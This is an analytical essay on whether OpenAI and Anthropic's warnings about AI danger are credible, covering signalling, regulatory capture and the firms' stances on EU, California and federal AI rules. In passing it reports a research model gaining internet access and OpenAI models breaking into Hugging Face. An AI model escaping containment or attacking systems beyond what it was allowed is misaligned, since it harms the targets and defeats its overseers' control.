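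Alexander also points out that independent experts are worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company and is not worried, so selling AI does not always lead people to warn about it.

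This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is real, and somewhat weaker evidence about Altman. It does not rule out commercial motives, because a sincere person can still choose the wording and timing that help the company most. Alexander's second argument limits how much credit the builders deserve, because if academics are just as worried about extinction, officials did not need to hear the warning from Altman or Amodei. The companies' special knowledge matters more for claims about what their own models have done.

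The warnings did have a political downside. The White House had criticised Anthropic's warnings in autumn 2025, so Amodei had reason to expect more hostility when he repeated them. But Democrats were more receptive, and they were about to win control of Congress. If no swarm of agents is able to take over the internet by September 2027, people will also hold Amodei's forecast against him, although he only said it "might" happen.

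### Pauses and releases as signals

An OpenAI spokesperson answered questions about the company's motives by pointing out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, ABC News reported. OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

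Pauses like these take time away from researchers and can let competitors catch up. Wimbish and Dayen argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) that the companies' finances could explain a slowdown better than safety does, because they are spending money very quickly. But a short pause would save relatively little, because a company still has to pay for chips it has bought or rented.

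A bigger problem is that OpenAI had other reasons to stop. The September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. After the Hugging Face break-in, any sensible company would have wanted to avoid another attack and the lawsuits and investigations that might follow. Suppose a company would pause 80% of the time if the risk to humanity were serious and 60% of the time if it were not. In the worked example, seeing the pause would raise an official's estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 10% to only 13%. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI took its immediate containment problems seriously.

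Both companies also released new models between their calls for restraint and the UN session on 23 September, as ABC News pointed out. Releasing a finished model does not strictly contradict a call to slow the development of more powerful ones. Carson (2026) notes in *The people building the most powerful AI* that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing internally. But releases bring in revenue that can pay for more training, and they pressure competitors to respond. An official who had just heard these calls for restraint could reasonably have wondered what the companies were giving up.

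The releases should not count too heavily against the warnings either. In the worked example, failing to make a sacrifice reduced the official's belief only slightly. A company can think its technology is dangerous and still release it to avoid falling behind in a race with competitors. But Altman told the Council that OpenAI was not locked in such a race, so it is harder for him to give that explanation.

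Outside scrutiny is closer to the kind of signal Spence described, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it. Carson, who leads an advocacy group for AI regulation, reported that Amodei and Altman had agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November and can ask them to delay publication. Either company could still end these arrangements if they became too awkward, so a contract or law preventing that would strengthen the signal.

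Former employees have made clearer personal sacrifices than the chief executives. Besides Coxon, Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. An executive could send a similar signal by giving up shares, or by stopping a profitable project before an incident forced the company to act. A longer pause would also be hard to explain as public relations if outsiders could verify it and competitors kept going.

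Anthropic's disputes with the US government may have helped its reputation. Sanchis found that Anthropic's share of media coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, and argued that its safety message resonated only after it clashed with the government over export controls and military AI. This fits the theory that people give more weight to actions that involve sacrifice than to words. But the increase in coverage doesn't show that readers found Anthropic more credible, because a dispute with the government would have made news either way.

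### How to measure the effect of being a builder

An experiment could isolate the effect without deceiving anyone. Altman, Amodei and Bengio all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so researchers could show all participants that statement and randomly vary which signatory they named. A comparison group would see it with no name. Any difference in belief between the groups would come from who was named, because the words would be identical.

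Altman and Bengio differ in fame and background as well as in what they sell, so comparing responses to their names alone would not isolate the effect of building AI. The researchers could also randomly tell some participants that the speaker had tested frontier models, and others that the speaker stood to make money from a stock market listing. Describing real but little-known researchers would reduce the effect of fame. Participants would rate the speaker's expertise and honesty separately, which would show whether building AI makes a speaker seem more expert but less honest.

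If about half the participants accepted the warning, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Congress has too few members for that, but the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and a survey of them could detect larger differences.

The researchers should ask about both belief in the danger and support for a specific rule, because trust in a company might increase one and reduce the other. They should also question the same people again a month later. If the sleeper effect applies, an executive's warning would by then be about as persuasive as a professor's.

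## Would the proposed rules have favoured the companies proposing them?

Critics have accused OpenAI and Anthropic of warning about AI to get rules that would hold back their competitors. The licences, tests and regulators that Altman and Amodei proposed would have imposed costs on their own companies. But a rule that imposes costs on a company can still benefit it if the rule hurts its competitors more.

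### How a rule can help the companies it binds

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and that it tends to benefit them. Established companies may want strict licensing, for example, because it keeps newcomers out. Stigler also linked the weight limits that US states set for lorries to the influence of the railways that competed with them.

Researchers now use the term regulatory capture more broadly. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. By this definition, a company that lobbies for weaker rules can also capture policy, and a rule that a company profits from is not capture if it serves the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know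 more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how companies can gain by raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule costs a company with $10 billion in annual sales $10 million a year, but drives out a smaller competitor. If the company can then raise its prices by 1% without losing customers, it earns an extra $100 million a year, or $90 million after paying for the rule. It would break even with a price rise of 0.1%.

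In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same rule. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban for moral reasons, while bootleggers support it because it closes the legal shops they compete with. The Baptists make a respectable case for the ban, which the bootleggers could not do themselves.

Bengio and Russell are closest to Yandle's Baptists, because they wanted strict rules and had no frontier model to sell. Altman and Amodei are harder to place, because they could fear AI and also profit from restrictions on it.

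### A $10 million rule

A hypothetical rule costs every AI company $10 million a year, whatever its size. The money could pay for a testing team, outside auditors and lawyers. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue, first if the rule covers every company and then if it exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Rule covers everyone | Rule exempts companies below $500 million |
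|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the rule's burden is 100 times as heavy for the smallest company as for the largest. The exemption removes the smallest company's costs, giving it a slight advantage over the largest. The middle company then has the heaviest burden, and a company just below the exemption limit might avoid growing past it.

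A threshold based on what a model can do would exempt a large company that made only weak models, but a company with $100 million in revenue would pay the full 10% if it trained a frontier model. A revenue threshold, by contrast, would exempt a well-funded lab that had built a dangerous model but not yet started selling it. Choosing between the two partly means choosing between protecting small companies and covering every dangerous model.

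Delays can matter more than fees. If approval takes three months, a large company can keep selling its older models while it waits. A start-up with only one product may have nothing to sell and could run out of money.

### The critics and the companies' replies

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and invests in AI start-ups, was one of the first prominent critics. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He called licensing a "colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that lobbyists had used this fear as a weapon.

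In a written statement for the Senate, Ng said that licensing or burdensome reporting requirements would "pull up the ladder" behind the established companies. He acknowledged that some people spreading fears about AI were sincere.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X in October 2023 that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture.

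Altman had given OpenAI's main answer to this charge at the Senate hearing in May. GeekWire reported that he wanted "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors" and thought any new rules should protect start-ups, including those creating their own models. This answers Ng's objection for small developers, but not for a large competitor that gives its models away, as Meta did.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI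 advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that a California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups used Anthropic's products, so harming them would make no sense.

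The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small companies. The point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that build apps on Claude bring Anthropic revenue, but those that train their own models might take revenue away. A rule that discouraged start-ups from training models could therefore give Anthropic more customers.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. He said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", in which models would have to wait in line for approval, as drivers do at state motor vehicle offices. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors".

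Kahn accepted that large companies can comply more cheaply, but thought this was a poor reason to have no rules. Food safety rules are probably easier for big chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is more reassuring about regulation in general than about frontier AI, where only a few companies can afford to compete even without rules.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, made a different argument. He told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the leading AI companies were "creating a wall or a moat within this sector" and using safety as the reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). He thought presenting themselves as the safest bet could help them attract investors and deals for computing power that smaller competitors needed.

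This moat does not depend on a law, so exempting small companies would not remove it. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which makes its coming stock market listing a less likely explanation for its position. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", ABC News reported. Neither reply addresses Rolfes's claim that a reputation for safety could keep money away from competitors.

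The critics also had self-interested reasons to dislike strict rules. Ng had start-ups, Meta made its models freely available, and Sacks had a background as a technology investor. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, and whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear while spending billions to advance AI. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture that would benefit the companies making them.

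### Three tests of the proposals

A rule's effect on competition depends on who it covers, who pays and who writes the standards. The table compares two proposals from 2023 and two from 2026 on these three points.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who pays | Who writes the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, 2023 | Developers above a threshold of capability or computing power | Not settled | A new federal agency, with independent auditors |
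| Amodei's testing regime, 2023 | "New and more powerful models", or possibly all models | Not settled, but more public funding for measurement | NIST, with outside experts doing some of the tests |
| Altman's standards forum, 2026 | Countries and companies that take part | Not settled | Governments, independent experts and others |
| Amodei's aviation-style regulator, 2026 | Not settled, but he favours exempting small companies | Not settled | A government regulator, if it follows the aviation model |

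**Altman's proposed licence** would at first have applied to OpenAI and a few other companies. It would have helped OpenAI most later, when a new company was about to reach the frontier. Altman wanted companies to need a licence to develop a model as well as to release it, so the agency could have stopped the newcomer before it had anything to sell. Being refused a licence would be a much bigger obstacle than a $10 million cost.

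A threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power could also have come to cover smaller companies. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and the threshold would then cover many more developers. Altman told senators that regulators would need to update it.

OpenAI's later behaviour does not fit the capture theory very well. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 showed that a competitor could come close to the American labs, which should have made a barrier to entry more valuable to OpenAI. But that May, Altman told senators that a heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous. He may have thought that an American licensing requirement would do little to stop a Chinese company, or that Congress would never pass one.

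Amodei's testing regime could have been harder on small developers if Congress had applied it to all models, because a company with little revenue would have needed to pay for the same tests as Anthropic. He also described a version covering only powerful models, which mostly would not have applied to small developers.

Anthropic would also have had a head start, because it had already spent six months working with biosecurity experts. A law requiring similar tests would have added little to its costs, while a competitor would have had to find its own experts and design its own tests. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to adopt its current practices so that competitors have to meet the same standard.

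Public funding could reduce this advantage, because a government laboratory could develop the tests and share them with everyone. Regulators can also adjust their fees. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new medicine but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

**Altman's standards forum** was a looser arrangement. In a July 2026 Financial Times article, he proposed an American-led body that would set standards, analyse risks and act as "a governance mechanism over the labs". He compared it with international bodies for aviation, finance and nuclear energy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

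The forum would also make "the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". OpenAI sells that technology, so each new participant could become a customer. Countries might hesitate to support a local competitor if doing so risked their access to American models. Mensch of Mistral had raised a similar concern at the G7, and Altman later told the Security Council that the standards should not entrench established companies.

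The answer would depend largely on who represented the "others" in the forum. If they were mainly from frontier labs, they could favour tests that suited their own models. Enforcement is also difficult because outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside a data centre. If the forum could not detect cheating, companies that followed its rules would be at a disadvantage to those that ignored them, which would hurt OpenAI if it complied.

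**Amodei wanted more prescriptive rules**, closer to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers and can ground it later. An equivalent for AI could delay Anthropic's own releases, which would cost the company money.

Aviation also shows how companies can influence a regulator that depends on their expertise. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress found serious failures in this system and tightened it. An AI regulator with too few experts might have to delegate in the same way, and at first most qualified people would work at the companies it regulated.

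*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition, and have more often exploited existing rules. It predicts that lawyers, healthcare providers, universities and other groups threatened by AI would also try to influence a central regulator. Their influence could hurt OpenAI and Anthropic as easily as it could help them.

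### Start-ups

Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models. A rule for frontier developers would affect these start-ups mainly through higher prices, later releases or fewer suppliers. They could also benefit if testing made the models more reliable.

A well-designed threshold would exempt start-ups that train small or specialised models, but they would suffer most if the rules covered all models. For start-ups trying to build a frontier model, compliance would probably be a small part of the expense. If compliance cost $10 million, it would add only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs on that scale.

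That argument works for fees but not for licences. A company that has raised $1 billion can pay for tests, but a new company may struggle to raise that much if investors think the government might refuse it a licence. Established companies would face the same risk of refusal, but they already have products and a record they can show the regulator.

### Open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the best reason to worry about the proposals. They cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and they cannot stop users from removing its safeguards. A rule that required recalls or continuous monitoring could amount to a ban on open-weight models, even if a company that kept its model on its own servers could comply easily.

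Altman wanted an agency that could revoke licences, and Amodei agreed in 2023 that there should be a way to recall a dangerous model. Both requirements would suit companies that sell access to models they control, because they can withdraw that access. Developers of open models cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. This makes open models hard to regulate, but it also increases the risk if one is dangerous, so a stricter rule for them could be justified on safety grounds.

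As an alternative, Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free* that he and LeCun wanted governments to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. A medical device that used AI would need to follow rules, for example, but the underlying model would not. This would protect open-weight developers, but it would do less to stop someone from using a downloaded model to help make a biological weapon, because that person would not apply for approval.

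Amodei said in August 2026 that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He also argued that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to run them. Kahn's account of Amodei's post does not explain how a developer could show that a powerful open model was safe enough to release. Ng's concern remains reasonable until someone answers that question.

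OpenAI's interests are less one-sided than Ng's charge implies, because it released open-weight models of its own in August 2025. But those models were weaker than its best ones, so OpenAI could still have gained from restrictions on the most capable open models.

### Chinese competitors

An American licensing requirement would not stop a company in China from training a model. If it raised costs only in the United States, it would help Chinese competitors, which is the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. Sacks argued that an AI regulator would put the United States at a disadvantage because China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, such as identifying AI-generated content.

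The result changes if the rule also covers models that people use in the United States. American businesses can download Chinese open-weight models, often for free, and a licensing rule for releases could make this illegal unless the developer passed American tests. OpenAI and Anthropic would then lose some of their cheapest competitors in the United States, though the Chinese models would still be available in other countries.

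Altman's forum might exclude Chinese companies from markets that adopted its standards, or give them a route into those markets if they complied. Amodei's clearest proposal for raising Chinese competitors' costs was chip controls, which were separate from his testing regime. In his 2025 statement, he said that selling American chips to Chinese data centres was a greater risk to the American lead than a state law for the largest companies. Chip controls directly limit what Chinese competitors can build, though supporters also defend the controls on national security grounds.

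### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, research organisations and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

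Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three interviewees doubted that it was happening. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The interviewees were more concerned about how companies shaped the discussion. Agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others, came up in fifteen interviews. Direct advocacy came up in thirteen, influence over academic research in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. Status, such as politicians' wish to be close to a fashionable chief executive, came up in seven.

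These findings count against the idea that licensing was the companies' main route to regulatory capture, but they reflect expert opinion rather than what companies did. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews are almost three years old. One expert said AI companies were not seeking a regulatory moat because they had not yet commercialised their products. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so that reason no longer applies.

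Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of regulatory capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of 27 types of behaviour, from lobbying to ignoring existing laws. The most common argument for industry's position, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

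This also suggests that AI companies more often resist rules than seek them. But the researchers counted reported behaviour and didn't measure whether it changed any policy. Some categories also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, each article's two readers had chosen identical labels for only 21 of the 100 articles.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the evidence in 2,664 public comments to US agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. If companies were capturing regulators by flooding them with technical material, business comments should have contained more evidence than the others.

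Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control the information regulators receive. They did not study private meetings or test whether the comments changed the final rules. They cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule matching what one group wants is not enough to prove capture. An agency might have reached the same conclusion without that group's influence.

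None of these studies calculated what the four proposals would have cost different companies. Doing so would require draft laws with specific thresholds and fees, rather than remarks at a hearing or in a newspaper article.

### Can a warning be true if the speaker gains from it?

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It resisted restrictions for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it was developing substitutes it could sell instead. DuPont could profit from the limits, but CFCs were damaging the ozone layer whether or not it did.

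Similarly, officials can test whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's market share has no bearing on the result. Even if Anthropic profited from the rules, that would not prove Amodei was insincere, since he had discussed the dangers of superintelligence before Anthropic existed.

The prospect of profit makes the proposal weaker evidence of the companies' sincerity, so officials need to assess the evidence for the danger separately.

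Officials who accept the warning can still change the rule. They could charge fees in proportion to revenue, pay independent scientists to write the tests, or set a deadline for the regulator to decide on a new company's application. If OpenAI or Anthropic opposed changes that kept the same safety requirements but removed its advantage, that would be much better evidence of a commercial motive than the original proposal is.

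## Did the companies back binding rules once these were on the table?

Since 2022, legislators in Europe, California and Washington have drafted rules that would bind OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI opposed these rules or tried to soften them until 2026, when it began asking for some of them. Anthropic supported more of them, but it first asked California for weaker enforcement, and in October 2026 its own draft of a federal bill angered safety advocates.

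### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets some of its strictest requirements, including traceability and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. In 2022, European lawmakers were debating whether general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should count as high-risk, because customers might use them for sensitive work such as hiring.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published European Commission records that Time had obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. That September, OpenAI sent officials a white paper asking for several changes:

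- The developer of a general-purpose model would avoid the high-risk duties if it banned high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
- Parliament would drop a proposal to treat a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text for human writing. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
- Developers could make most safety updates without repeating the assessment that a system complies with the law.
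- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions for a person to check, would not count as high-risk.

OpenAI had a good argument for the first change. Under the draft, a developer could lose its exemption if it had reason to think people might misuse its model, which would have given developers a reason not to look for misuse. The safety-update exception also made sense, since a delay in fixing a dangerous fault can hurt users. But OpenAI's wording would have exempted developers from the strict duties because of precautions they had largely designed themselves. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was in effect saying "trust us to self-regulate".

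The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave developers of the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI had asked for this, and Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar treatment. In October 2022, the US government also warned that applying the risk-management duties to every general-purpose developer would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

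OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, so the company was not reversing the position he took there. The licences he proposed were also for much more capable models than GPT-3. His conduct after the testimony is harder to defend. Later in May 2023, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark.

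### SB 1047 in California

In 2024, California senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training and be able to shut the model down. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they would also have had to assess the model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The original bill would have let the state sue a developer whose precautions fell short, even if nobody had been harmed. It was milder than Altman's 2023 proposal because it did not require a licence.

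In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that developers should have to publish safety protocols, but it wanted each company to decide what its protocol contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if one was imminent or if a company had no protocol, failed to follow its protocol or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable.

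Anthropic also asked California to:

- drop the proposed agency that would oversee frontier models
- give companies 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours
- protect fewer whistleblowers, leaving out contractors
- let a company lock up a dangerous model under high security instead of deleting it.

Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for the state to enforce detailed standards. It had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own safety policy to a product, and it feared that an inexperienced agency would lock the industry into poor practices. It thought companies would learn faster if they could experiment and knew they would be liable for a catastrophe.

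This was weaker than what Amodei had recommended to the Senate a year earlier. He had already said then that the science of testing was in its infancy, but he wanted to stop companies from releasing models that failed tests while researchers improved the science. Anthropic now used the immaturity of the science as a reason to wait. Liability is also least useful for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay damages that far exceed its value.

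California's legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, dropping the new agency and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Amodei, who signed the letter, still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm. He wrote that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that he did not expect Congress to act in time.

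On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government had the expertise to handle biological and other national security risks, and that different state laws would slow innovation. He also warned that companies and engineers might leave California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was mostly right, because Kwon objected more to a state enforcing the rules than to the rules themselves. Kwon had a point about expertise. But the three bills in Congress that he said OpenAI supported would have backed the new federal AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computing power and improved AI education, without requiring companies to test their models or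 allowing the government to block them. OpenAI was therefore rejecting a binding state law in favour of a federal one that Congress was not close to passing.

Two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company's opposition to SB 1047 (DailyAI, *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024). But some of the bill's critics did not sell AI products. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), for example, welcomed the amendments in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but said substantial problems remained. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

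### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on disclosure. Large frontier developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and a risk summary before releasing a powerful new model. They would also have to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. The bill protected whistleblowers and included financial penalties, but it gave California no power to stop a release.

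Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, before the legislature's final vote. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It said the bill would require practices that it and other frontier companies already followed, so that competitors could not gain an advantage by dropping them. A press release from Wiener's office on the California State Senate website also said the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law.

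Supporting SB 53 therefore required little of Anthropic. The company did give up the freedom to drop those practices later, and it asked for future rules to require more detail about tests. But SB 53 was much weaker than the testing rules Amodei had recommended in 2023.

OpenAI did not endorse the bill. Four weeks earlier, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplication and that federal agencies, unlike a state, could run tests involving classified information. He also wanted to exempt smaller developers.

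A federal agreement would have been a poor substitute for SB 53 because these agreements were voluntary and OpenAI already had one. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could have met its California obligations without publishing a safety framework. The EU code was a better substitute because its requirements were similar to California's, but for the same reason, complying with SB 53 would have added little work for a company that had signed the code.

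OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it in September 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A year later, OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws it "has supported". Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, called a similar statement "a little funny".

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the previous month, and this had not triggered any duty to disclose the incident. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing, before release. But California's legislative session was about to end, and Hugging Face's chief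 executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI's request.

OpenAI then endorsed four more California bills, including one on organisations that assess AI risks and another on standards for AI auditors. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, it admitted that it had not previously endorsed some of them and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. All four had already passed the legislature, so its support could influence only whether Newsom signed them.

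### Pre-emption of state laws

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House on the government's planned AI strategy requested pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The proposal would have protected companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

Altman's 2023 proposal could have included pre-emption, because a federal licensing agency might reasonably replace 50 state agencies. In 2025, though, OpenAI asked the federal government to replace binding state rules with a voluntary scheme. Complying with many different laws is a burden, but Congress could solve that with a single binding law.

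That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article in June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he pointed out that no federal law required AI companies to publish their safety policies or give outside researchers access to their models. He wanted a national transparency standard, which he said could then replace state laws.

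Amodei again asked for less than he had in 2023, since a transparency standard would not stop a dangerous release. But he defended the states' right to pass stricter laws, including ones that could have constrained Anthropic. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, Inside Privacy reported. With a margin that large, his article probably did not decide the vote.

A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Less than a week later, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

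Anthropic also published a framework for such a law. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Quartz (2026) quoted Amodei as writing that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". This fits his letter about SB 1047 from 22 months earlier, in which he said stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

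Even people who wanted federal safety rules disagreed about what to give up for them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, published in July, Bullock (2026) judged the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption of state laws.

By September, OpenAI wanted states to keep passing laws until Congress acted. It hoped states would adopt similar rules that Congress could later turn into a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". This was a big change from its 2025 request for protection from state rules, although it still wanted federal law to take over eventually.

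### The Senate talks in 2026

The most promising federal bill in 2026 came from talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

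On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that frontier labs and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on the bill's unpublished text. Altman had met Cruz on 29 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI supported the talks more strongly than any other lab. It also publicly asked for mandatory national rules that would apply only to the few labs with the most capable systems, and said it expected to support any bill that materially raised safety standards. Altman had opposed heavy-handed prior approval in May 2025, so supporting a bill that could let the government block releases was a real change. But the bill would also have given OpenAI the pre-emption it had wanted since 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI valued the safety rules without knowing which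 part of the bill it would have given up.

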